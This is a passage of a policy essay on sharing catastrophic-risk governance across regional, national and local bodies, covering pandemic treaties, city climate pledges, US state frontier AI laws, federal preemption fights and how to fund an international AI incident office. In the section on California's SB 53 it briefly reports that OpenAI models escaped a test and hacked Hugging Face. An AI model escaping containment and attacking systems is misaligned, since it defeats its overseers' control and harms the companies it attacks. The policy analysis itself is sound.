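A regional body can act quickly. In early February 2020 only two laboratories in Africa, one in Senegal and one in South Africa, could test for the new coronavirus. Africa CDC and WHO trained staff from other countries and sent test kits, and within about three months more than forty countries could test. In August 2024 Africa CDC declared mpox a continental emergency, a day before WHO declared a global one.

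However, the declaration could not itself supply vaccine. Africa CDC estimated that the continent needed 10 million doses. The first delivery to the Democratic Republic of Congo, the worst-affected country, came three weeks after the declaration and contained fewer than 100,000 doses, donated by the EU.

Africa CDC also could not make an unwilling government cooperate. Tanzania stopped publishing its Covid-19 case numbers in the spring of 2020 and did not resume for more than a year. Africa CDC and WHO both failed to change the government's mind. WHO's International Health Regulations already legally required Tanzania to share such information, but they set no penalty for failing to do so. A treaty making Africa CDC's requests binding would therefore not have been enough without some consequence for refusing.

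The EU's advantage is that the Commission can take a member state to court, but only where members have agreed to common rules. Members have kept most health decisions for themselves, and the EU's disease agency mainly gives advice, much as Africa CDC does.

### Where the Pandemic Agreement stands

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, does not yet bind any state, although WHO describes it as legally binding. States cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

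The group negotiating the annex missed its May 2026 deadline for delivering it to the Assembly. After a round of talks that ended on 13 November, states committed to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Tovar da Silva Nunes, a Brazilian ambassador involved in the talks, reported considerable progress on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, as quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's global health ambassador and a former co-chair of the negotiations on the main agreement, joined the group's leadership in November, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

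The annex is supposed to settle an exchange. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. The agreement divides the work roughly as follows:

- **States** must improve surveillance, prevention and their health systems. The annex will govern what they do with a new pathogen.
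- **WHO** would run the sharing system and distribute the products according to need. It would also coordinate a supply network, on a budget that is already under strain.
- **Manufacturers** that join the system would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, each would aim to set aside 20 per cent of its output of relevant products for WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

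A participating factory that makes 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to supply WHO with 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. This duty would come from a contract rather than a law, so no one could force a company to accept it, but it could cover companies whose home states have not joined the agreement. Covering such companies matters because the United States, home to several large manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026.

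Negotiators discussed several basic assignments in September without reaching consensus, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The open questions included what a state must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases take part, and to whom the PABS system's advisory group reports. Negotiators also had not settled how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" or whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own sharing framework.

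Delegates told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. One of the pandemic agreement's architects warned instead that delay could endanger the process, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Both have a point. A vague annex would leave laboratories unsure of their duties in an outbreak, but every missed deadline leaves the finished parts of the agreement without legal force. The negotiators had a named group and a deadline for completing the text, but no provision for missing it. They could have let states sign the main agreement first and add the annex later, but developing countries would then have lost much of their leverage over its terms.

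### When a regional layer helps

A regional body has the advantage of scale. Malta or Luxembourg could hardly employ enough specialists to examine a frontier model, but the EU can hire one team for all its members. The EU also has more influence over foreign companies than a small state does. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the AI Act covers companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market. Few developers want to give up a market of about 450 million people.

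The evidence that regional bodies are more trusted and act faster is thinner. A government may take advice more readily from its neighbours than from WHO, but Tanzania ignored advice from both. Africa CDC's work on testing was fast and valuable, but WHO was also involved in it. Africa CDC issued its mpox declaration a day before WHO did, which probably made little practical difference.

But an extra layer also takes time and lets everyone blame someone else. The Commission can blame states that have named no authorities, and states can blame technical standards that arrived late. Both complaints helped to justify postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and no government or official faced consequences for the delay.

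Much depends on whether the regional body replaces national work or only comes before it. Suppose each of 27 national authorities independently has a 97 per cent chance of being ready on time, and a single regional office has an 80 per cent chance.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that every country has cover on time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 national authorities | 0.97^27 | 44% |
| One regional office instead | 0.80 | 80% |
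| Regional office first, then 27 national authorities | 0.80 × 0.97^27 | 35% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the AI Office should supervise frontier models, where one gap could endanger everybody. National authorities do better at tasks where a failure harms only the country where it happens, because on average 97 per cent of countries are covered. The worst arrangement is for every state to wait for the regional office before starting its own work.

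In the plan for laboratory inspections, the regional body could write the common standard and employ the few inspectors qualified to enter the most dangerous laboratories. National inspectors could visit the others. The plan should also set a date from which WHO's existing laboratory guidance applies if the regional standard is late, so that no ministry can use the delay to postpone its inspections.

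## Decide what provinces and cities should do

If a virus leaked from one of those laboratories, the local fire service would probably arrive before the national inspectors. The city's health officers would trace the people exposed. The city may also have decided, years earlier, whether the laboratory could be next to a school.

Provinces and cities hold several powers that matter for catastrophic risks. They enforce building codes, which affect how much energy a building uses and whether it survives a storm. They control land use, so a county can often refuse permission for a data centre. They run buses, ambulances and fire engines, and buy enough of them to influence what manufacturers offer. Their health officers can act faster than higher levels of government. Six counties around San Francisco told residents to stay at home on 16 March 2020, three days before California did. In a federation,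 provinces also make much of the general law. US states write most criminal law and most of the rules for when an injured person can sue a company.

The presumption that a task belongs at the lowest level able to do it leaves open whether these bodies are in fact able.

### Measured cuts in city emissions

Climate policy offers the most evidence because thousands of cities have promised to cut emissions, though measured results are much scarcer than pledges. The C40 network includes about a hundred large cities, and the Global Covenant of Mayors has more than 10,000 members of all sizes.

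The largest study, *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (Hsu et al., 2020), examined more than 1,000 cities in the Covenant's European branch and found about 60 per cent on track to meet their 2020 targets. C40 announced in 2019 that emissions had peaked in 30 of its 94 member cities and had since fallen there by an average of 22 per cent. C40 did this analysis itself and has an interest in reporting progress.

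Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Pledges and progress* (Samuel Markolf and colleagues, 2020) found that only 45 of the 100 largest cities in the United States had both an emissions target and a baseline to measure it against. About two thirds of the cities whose progress could be tracked were behind on their targets. Wei, Wu and Chen (2021) studied 167 cities worldwide and found emissions inventories they could compare over time for only 42. Emissions had fallen in 30 of those, or 71 per cent of the cities with usable data but 18 per cent of the full sample.

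These figures probably overstate the effect of pledges, because cities that join a climate network tend to be keener to cut emissions than those that don't, and cities that are missing their targets have less reason to file their next inventory. National policy also explains some of the reductions. London's emissions fell largely because Britain stopped burning coal for electricity. None of these studies can show what the same cities would have emitted without a pledge.

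The inventories also contain errors. Kevin Gurney and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of greenhouse gas emissions in U.S. cities*, compared the reports of 48 cities with independent estimates and found that the cities under-reported by 18 per cent on average. If a city under-reports by the same percentage every year, the percentage cut it reports is still right. But if it counts everything in its first inventory and under-reports by 18 per cent in its second, it will appear to have cut emissions by 18 per cent even if they haven't changed.

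Many cities that track their emissions are reducing them, but it's unclear how much of the reduction the cities caused. A climate plan can reasonably make cities responsible for buildings and local transport, which they control, and should have someone else check their emissions totals.

### 100 Resilient Cities

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, launched 100 Resilient Cities in 2013. It paid for a chief resilience officer in each member city, usually for two years, and helped the officer write a strategy for floods, earthquakes and other shocks. In April 2019, after committing about $164 million, the foundation announced that it would close the programme that summer.

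More than fifty cities had published strategies, and many had only begun to carry them out. The foundation later provided a smaller sum to keep the officers in touch, and a successor network continues the work. But the cities had made their plans expecting the programme's staff and partners to help with the expensive work of carrying them out.

The foundation was entitled to change its priorities, and it had funded the salary for two years without promising permanent support. But the grant's design left a city with a plan and nobody to run it unless the city had moved the officer's salary into its own budget. A funder could avoid much of this by making the first grant conditional on the city paying a growing share of the salary each year.

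### What New York City could police

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses discrimination in hiring, not catastrophic risk, but it is a useful example because it required a city to police AI and others have checked how well the city did.

Since July 2023, an employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants in New York City must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation.

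For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

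The New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 of how New York City enforces its law on hiring software. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is not surprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The city's helpline misrouted three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

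The department could easily fix some of these problems by consulting the city's technology office and inspecting employers without waiting for complaints. But a department that struggles to check whether a document is on a website could hardly judge whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Disaster duties without the money

A national government can also hand duties to provinces and cities that haven't asked for them. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order stating that disaster preparedness is "most effectively owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels". It called for a national resilience strategy and a review of federal preparedness policy.

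There is a good argument for giving provinces and cities more of the responsibility and more of the cost. Local officials know which roads flood, and a US state that expects the federal government to pay for rebuilding has less reason to stop people from building on the coast. If the state had to pay more of the cost itself, it might restrict that building more strictly.

The federal government withdrew money from states and cities while giving them more duties. In April 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cancelled its main programme for reducing damage from future disasters, which had selected about $4.5 billion worth of projects, such as flood walls and stronger power lines. About twenty US states sued. In August a federal judge barred FEMA from spending the money on anything else, and in December the judge ruled that the cancellation was unlawful. The ruling protected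 money that Congress had already provided, but it could not guarantee funding for later years.

An executive order also cannot amend the Stafford Act, the law under which the federal government normally pays at least 75 per cent of the cost of repairing public facilities after a major disaster. Transferring the whole cost would require Congress to change the law.

US states would also struggle to pay for disaster recovery on their own. Suppose each of the fifty has a 2 per cent chance per year of a disaster that costs $20 billion. The average cost is $400 million per state per year, which most could afford. But nearly all states must balance their budgets, and one with an annual budget of $30 billion could not pay $20 billion in a single year. If all fifty pool the risk, they can expect about one such disaster a year and pay $400 million each. The federal government already pools the risk,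 and it can borrow in a bad year. Preparation is easier than recovery to hand down to states and local governments, though many county emergency managers depend on a federal grant for part of their salary.

### California and New York regulate frontier developers

US states have regulated frontier AI on their own initiative. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The largest must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all of them must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Illinois has enacted a third law, and all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

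SB 53 did not cover an important incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrow scope a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

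OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI may have broken the existing version. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outside group could make that accusation only because the law had turned the company's own framework into a public obligation, but that does not mean California has the staff to investigate it.

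### One rulebook or several

Companies that sell the same model everywhere would prefer one set of rules. If two US states define an incident differently, engineers must work out two sets of duties during an emergency. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents a uniform national standard as the way to avoid conflicting state rules. The federal government can also hire specialists and consult its intelligence agencies.

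The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The count is also a poor guide to how much states regulate frontier AI, because most of the 131 laws concern other matters, such as deepfakes. Frontier developers face three laws, which are similar to one another.

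The best argument for leaving US states free to act is that they have passed laws while Congress has passed nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committees by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. One state's experiments also help other governments. New York tried a shorter deadline than California's, and Congress can now learn from the gap that the OpenAI hack exposed.

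A careless developer in California could harm people anywhere, which is a reason for a national rule. But developers rarely train a separate model for each US state, so when California makes its developers more careful, people in other states and countries benefit too. These spillovers make a national minimum more valuable but give little reason for a national maximum.

### The federal attempts to override

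In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The White House then tried other means of blocking US state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

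This kind of pressure may work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI were pending. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state senate after a letter from the administration, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Both legislatures may have had other reasons.

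The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out the bill's duties in tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess their safety continuously. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, initially for up to 45 days.

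As introduced, the bill would bar US states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for children. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Enforcement is shared "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure", according to an explanatory note on the June draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). US states would lose the power to write rules in these areas but become a backstop for enforcing the federal ones, which is sensible if the federal rules are good.

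The timing was less sensible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would start immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The officials responsible would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules. The June draft had limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill had no end date. It would be safer to let each state rule lapse only once its federal replacement is in operation.

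On 16 October, Politico published a rival text, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override much the same state laws but give the federal government less power in return. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

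Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would stop legislatures and courts in US states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Evaluators would need no licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Since state laws would be overridden too, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. The requirement to go to court guards against a government abusing its power to shut down a company it dislikes, but that concern doesn't explain why Commerce should be unable to set standards.

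The draft was in tension with Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). After the leak, it called the draft's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

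The FRONTIER Act has since been revised to leave more room for US state laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast noted that the full text was not yet out. The wording will matter, because "more protective" is hard to judge when laws differ in several ways. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but a law with a short deadline and a narrow definition of an incident might protect people less than a law with a longer deadline and a broader definition.

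As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). This makes a federal law that sets minimum standards more likely than one that bars states from setting stricter ones, though President Trump could veto either.

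### Four tests for handing a task down

Before giving a province or city a task, a planner should check that it has the legal power, enough trained staff, and funding that will still be there in five years. The task's costs and benefits should also fall mostly within its borders. The ratings below are rough and will vary from place to place.

| Task | Legal power | Staff | Stable money | Few spillovers | Sensible home |
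|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a flood-resistant building code | Yes | Usually | Yes, if permit fees cover it | Yes | City |
| Tracing contacts in an outbreak | Usually | Too few in a large outbreak | Often not | No | City, with national funding and reserve staff |
| Rebuilding after a major hurricane | Yes | Some | No | Mostly | Province or US state, with national funding |
| Testing a frontier AI model | Sometimes, in a federation | Rarely | Possibly, from fees on developers | No | National or regional body |

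When a city fails a test, the task doesn't always have to move to a higher level of government. If the city lacks money, it needs a grant that lasts as long as the duty does. If it lacks expertise, it can share a specialist with other cities. Where spillovers are large, the higher level should set a minimum standard and let the city exceed it.

In the laboratory plan, the city's fire service passes the first and last tests because it already answers emergency calls and mostly protects people nearby. It probably fails the second because few firefighters have trained to enter a building where a dangerous virus is loose. The national health ministry should pay for that training every year, and the laboratory should have to give the fire service a current floor plan before receiving its first sample.

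## Match every task to a source of money

Most tasks that reduce catastrophic risk never finish, so they need recurring income. For example, firefighters who train for a laboratory accident will have to train again, because some of them will leave and the laboratory will change. An unfunded mandate is a task assigned without the money or staff to do it. A plan can create one even if it names a funder, because the funder may be free to stop paying.

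The main sources of money differ in who sets the amount, who can withdraw it, and how the recipient can spend it.

| Source | Who sets the amount | Who can withdraw | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | All member states, by formula | A state that leaves or pays late | Anything in the approved budget |
| Voluntary gifts | Each donor | Each donor, when the gift ends | Usually only what the donor chooses |
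| Trust fund | Donors pledge, and a board makes grants | Donors, or parliaments that refuse to pay | The fund's stated purpose |
| Industry levy | Governments, or a body they control | A state that leaves the scheme, but rarely a company | The purpose in the treaty or law |
| Compulsory insurance | The law sets the cover, and insurers set the price | An insurer that refuses cover | Claims, after the harm |
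| Philanthropy | The foundation | The foundation | Whatever the foundation chooses |

### Dues and gifts at WHO

An assessed contribution is a payment that members owe an international organisation under a fixed formula. WHO's formula depends mainly on the size of each country's economy. But most of WHO's income comes from voluntary gifts, and donors tie more than 85 per cent of that money to specific programmes, according to *World Health Organization at a crossroads*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Leclerc, 2026). Because of these restrictions, WHO struggled to redirect money quickly when Covid-19 arrived.

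WHO members raised their dues in 2023 and again, by 20 per cent, in May 2025. They want dues to cover half the budget by 2030. Leclerc puts the current share at around 40 per cent, which looks too high. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* gives planned dues of $537.4 million for 2026 without the United States, or about $1.07 billion over WHO's two-year budget. That is about a quarter of the $4.2 billion base budget and 17 per cent of the full $6.2 billion, which also covers polio eradication and emergency appeals.

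If the United States had remained a member, WHO dues would have come to $692.9 million. Its exit in January 2026 cost WHO about $155 million a year in dues, which the other members did not make up. WHO drafted the new dues on what it calls the "78% model", which appears to leave the American 22 per cent uncollected instead of spreading it over everyone else.

WHO lost far more in American gifts than in American dues. The United States contributed $1.28 billion in 2022–23. Two years of dues, even at the higher 2025 rate, would come to about $270 million, so roughly four fifths of the money was voluntary. Leclerc attributes a $1.3 billion shortfall and the loss of a quarter of WHO's staff to the American withdrawal. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

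By February 2026 WHO had raised about 85 per cent of its two-year core budget. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the executive board that without the higher dues "we would have been in a far worse situation", as UN News (2026) reported. The latest increase brings in about $90 million a year, far too little to replace the American money.

China now pays the largest dues to WHO, but its voluntary contributions stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China was one of only two states to speak against the increase when WHO's board discussed it.

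### Funds with a single purpose

A trust fund holds money for a single purpose, separate from an organisation's general budget. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Donor and recipient countries are equally represented on its board, according to the fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), so donors cannot direct the grants alone.

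The Pandemic Fund started with $1.4 billion in pledges, while campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that gap as an annual one. In 2024 the fund set out to raise another $2 billion, and by that November it had secured $982 million, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. By June 2026, 28 governments and other contributors had pledged a total of nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). That is about 8 per cent of the estimated gap over three and a half years. Other funders also help close the gap, but the fund itself is short of money, since countries have asked for more than six times what it had to give.

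The fund advertises a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but only $1.4 billion of that is its own grants. Recipient countries are putting in $4.0 billion, and international partners such as development banks $6.1 billion. Some of these contributors would probably have spent part of their money on health anyway, so the $11.5 billion figure overstates what the fund has added.

Pledges can also go unpaid. The World Bank's template for contributions to the fund lets a donor promise money "subject to legislative appropriations", so a parliament can later refuse to pay what a minister has signed for.

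The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has a firmer basis, because it was part of the bargain that brought developing countries into the treaty. Richer states pay the extra cost of compliance for poorer ones, such as new equipment that lets a refrigerator factory use a safer gas. According to the Multilateral Fund, an expert panel estimates every three years what developing countries will need, and all the treaty's parties then agree on a sum. The first budget, for 1991–93, was $160 million, and the budget for 2024–26 was $965 million.

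In November 2026 the panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The fund will have between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the large unspent balance suggests that recipients could not use all the earlier money on schedule. Even under a successful treaty with regular, public estimates of need, donors decide how much of that need to meet.

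### Charging the industry

WHO's framework for sharing pandemic influenza viruses, which Daws called a breakthrough short of money, charges the companies that benefit. Manufacturers of influenza vaccines, tests and medicines that use WHO's network of influenza laboratories together pay $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The negotiators intended this to cover about half of the network's running costs. WHO uses a yearly questionnaire to identify which companies should pay, and sets each one's share according to its type and capacity. It can spend the money on preparing for an influenza pandemic, responding to one, and running the framework. The total has barely changed for more than a decade, so inflation has reduced its value.

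The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds have a better formula. They pay fishermen, hotels and others for damage from tanker spills, under treaties that governments negotiated through the UN's shipping agency. The IOPC Funds (2025) describe how the main fund raises its money:

1. Each member state reports every company that received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year.
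2. An assembly of the member states decides how much money the fund needs.
3. The fund divides that sum by the total tonnage, which gives a rate per tonne.
4. The fund sends each company an invoice. The money does not normally pass through a national treasury.

In November 2025 the assembly asked for £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Companies had received about 1.445 billion tonnes of oil in 2024, so the rate was £0.0055 a tonne. A company that had received 10 million tonnes owed about £55,000. Separate levies for three large spills brought the total to £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

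The general levy rises and falls with need, and was zero in 2020 and £12.2 million in 2021. Companies also get back what the fund doesn't use. They paid £78 million after the tanker *Nakhodka* sank off Japan in 1997, and the fund later returned £38.3 million.

Companies in India received 17 per cent of the oil in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10 per cent each, according to the IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026). No country therefore provides as large a share as the United States did of WHO's dues. The United States never joined and has its own fund. Its absence does less harm than it would elsewhere, because the levy falls on oil when it lands in a member state, so an American company that imports crude into Italy pays the levy too. A member state could leave to spare its refineries the levy, but its coast would lose the fund's protection.

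### Compulsory insurance and philanthropy

Tanker owners must carry insurance, which pays before the oil levy does. Most insure one another through mutual associations, which pool their largest claims. The owners of 7,814 ships have also joined a voluntary agreement that shifts some of the cost of spills from small tankers back to shipowners, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. If a review finds that either shipowners or oil receivers have borne more than 60 per cent of the total cost of claims, the two sides are supposed to correct the balance.

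Insurance can compensate victims without a new tax, but it cannot pay the salaries of people who watch for danger. Its payouts are also limited. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the most that victims of an oil spill can receive, from all layers of compensation combined, at about $1 billion, and a severe pandemic would do more damage than that in its first days.

Foundations can act faster than governments and take more risk, but they rarely have enough money to replace government funding. In the latest fundraising round for the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, companies and foundations gave $1.34 billion, of which the Gates Foundation pledged $912 million. The United States cut its own pledge by more than that $1.34 billion total, from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes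 Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

A foundation is a good source of money for a pilot project or the first two years of a new office. The plan for anything permanent should name who will take over the payments, a need the Rockefeller Foundation's resilience officers learned about from experience.

### What governments spend on AI safety bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most predictable budget. Plans published by DSIT, the former technology ministry, allocated it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. A four-year plan lets the institute offer scientists stable jobs. But inflation will erode the flat annual sum while AI models become harder to test, and the Cabinet Office, which inherited the plan, could revise it.

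Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has much less money. NIST (2026) gives CAISI's budget as $11.0 million, an amount OpenAI takes in about every two hours. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise that to $28.0 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million.

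CAISI is also a clear case of an unfunded mandate. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it a long list of tasks. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for those related to the country's readiness for AI. The think tank wants CAISI to grow, so its estimate may be too high. But even if the true cost were half that, the requested $28 million would cover only two thirds of it.

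The EU AI Office draws on both the European Commission's administrative budget and its digital programmes, so its cost is hard to compare with those of the other two. The Commission reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. The EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time, so the AI Office depends less than CAISI on an annual vote, though it competes with the rest of the Commission for posts.

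Taxpayers fund all three bodies. The companies whose models they examine pay nothing towards the cost.

### An AI incident office at $200 million a year

Suppose governments agree to set up an international office that collects reports of serious AI incidents, investigates them and warns other countries. The office would cost $200 million a year, which the governments could pay for with dues or a levy.

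Under the UN's scale of assessments for 2025–27, the dues would look like this:

| Payer | Share | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $44.0 million |
| China | 20.0% | $40.0 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $13.9 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $11.4 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | $8.0 million |
| Each of the smallest payers | 0.001% | $2,000 |

If the United States left, the office would be $44 million short. It could cut more than a fifth of its work, as WHO in effect did, or ask the other members to pay 28 per cent more. The increase would raise China's bill to about $51 million, or 26 per cent of the budget, although the UN caps every member's share at 22 per cent. China probably would not agree, since it opposed a 20 per cent increase at WHO. A member can also harm the office by paying late. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its General Assembly vote only once it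 owes two full years of dues.

The alternative is a levy of 0.1 per cent on frontier developers' revenue. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so OpenAI alone would owe about $50 million, a quarter of the office's budget. The office would therefore depend on its largest payer slightly more than it would under dues, but a company could not avoid the levy by resigning, as a member could avoid dues.

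To raise the other $150 million, the levy would have to cover another $150 billion of revenue, and whether it does depends largely on which revenue counts. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the levy applied to all of a developer's revenue, Alphabet alone would owe twice the cost of the office. If it applied only to revenue from AI, Alphabet would have to decide how much of its search advertising revenue to include. Developers that sell through cloud companies raise a similar problem, because they can report either the full price the customer pays or only their own share.

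The levy's legal reach matters even more. If it applied only to developers based in member states, the office would lose most of its income whenever the United States stayed out. The oil funds avoid this problem by charging for oil where it is unloaded. An AI levy could do the same by charging for revenue earned in member states, wherever the developer is based. If half of OpenAI's sales were in those states, it would owe $25 million.

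A fixed rate would also make the office's budget rise and fall with the industry's revenue. It would be better to copy the oil funds again by agreeing on the budget first, then dividing it by the chargeable revenue to set the rate. A budget of $200 million would require a rate of 0.08 per cent on revenue of $250 billion. If revenue fell to $160 billion, the rate would rise to 0.125 per cent and the office would still receive $200 million.

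Governments could split the cost, with $100 million from dues and $100 million from the levy on sales, which would cut American dues from $44 million a year to $22 million. But if the United States left, the office would also lose the levy on American sales, so it would still need a reserve. The main oil fund plans to hold £19 million in working capital in 2026, more than three times its yearly administrative budget, though it also uses this money to start paying claims. A reserve of $100 million would let the AI office replace the full $44 million in American dues for a little over two years, which may be long enough to find another payer.

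Dues are easier to set up, because the formula already exists and no one has to define AI revenue. The levy is fairer, since those who create the risk pay for monitoring it, and harder to stop once it exists. It would probably make sense to begin with dues and write the levy, with a starting date, into the founding treaty.

### When the regulated pay the regulator

A levy makes the office depend on the companies it investigates. The office may then begin to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call "capture." For example, a company that pays a large share of the levy might hint that it would support a bigger budget if the next report were milder.

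Many regulators charge the companies they oversee. Britain's offshore environmental regulator, OPRED, charges oil and gas operators under *A Charging Scheme Made Under Regulation 6 of the Offshore Petroleum Activities* (2026). Whether such charges threaten a regulator's independence depends largely on whether the company can choose whom it pays, and how much.
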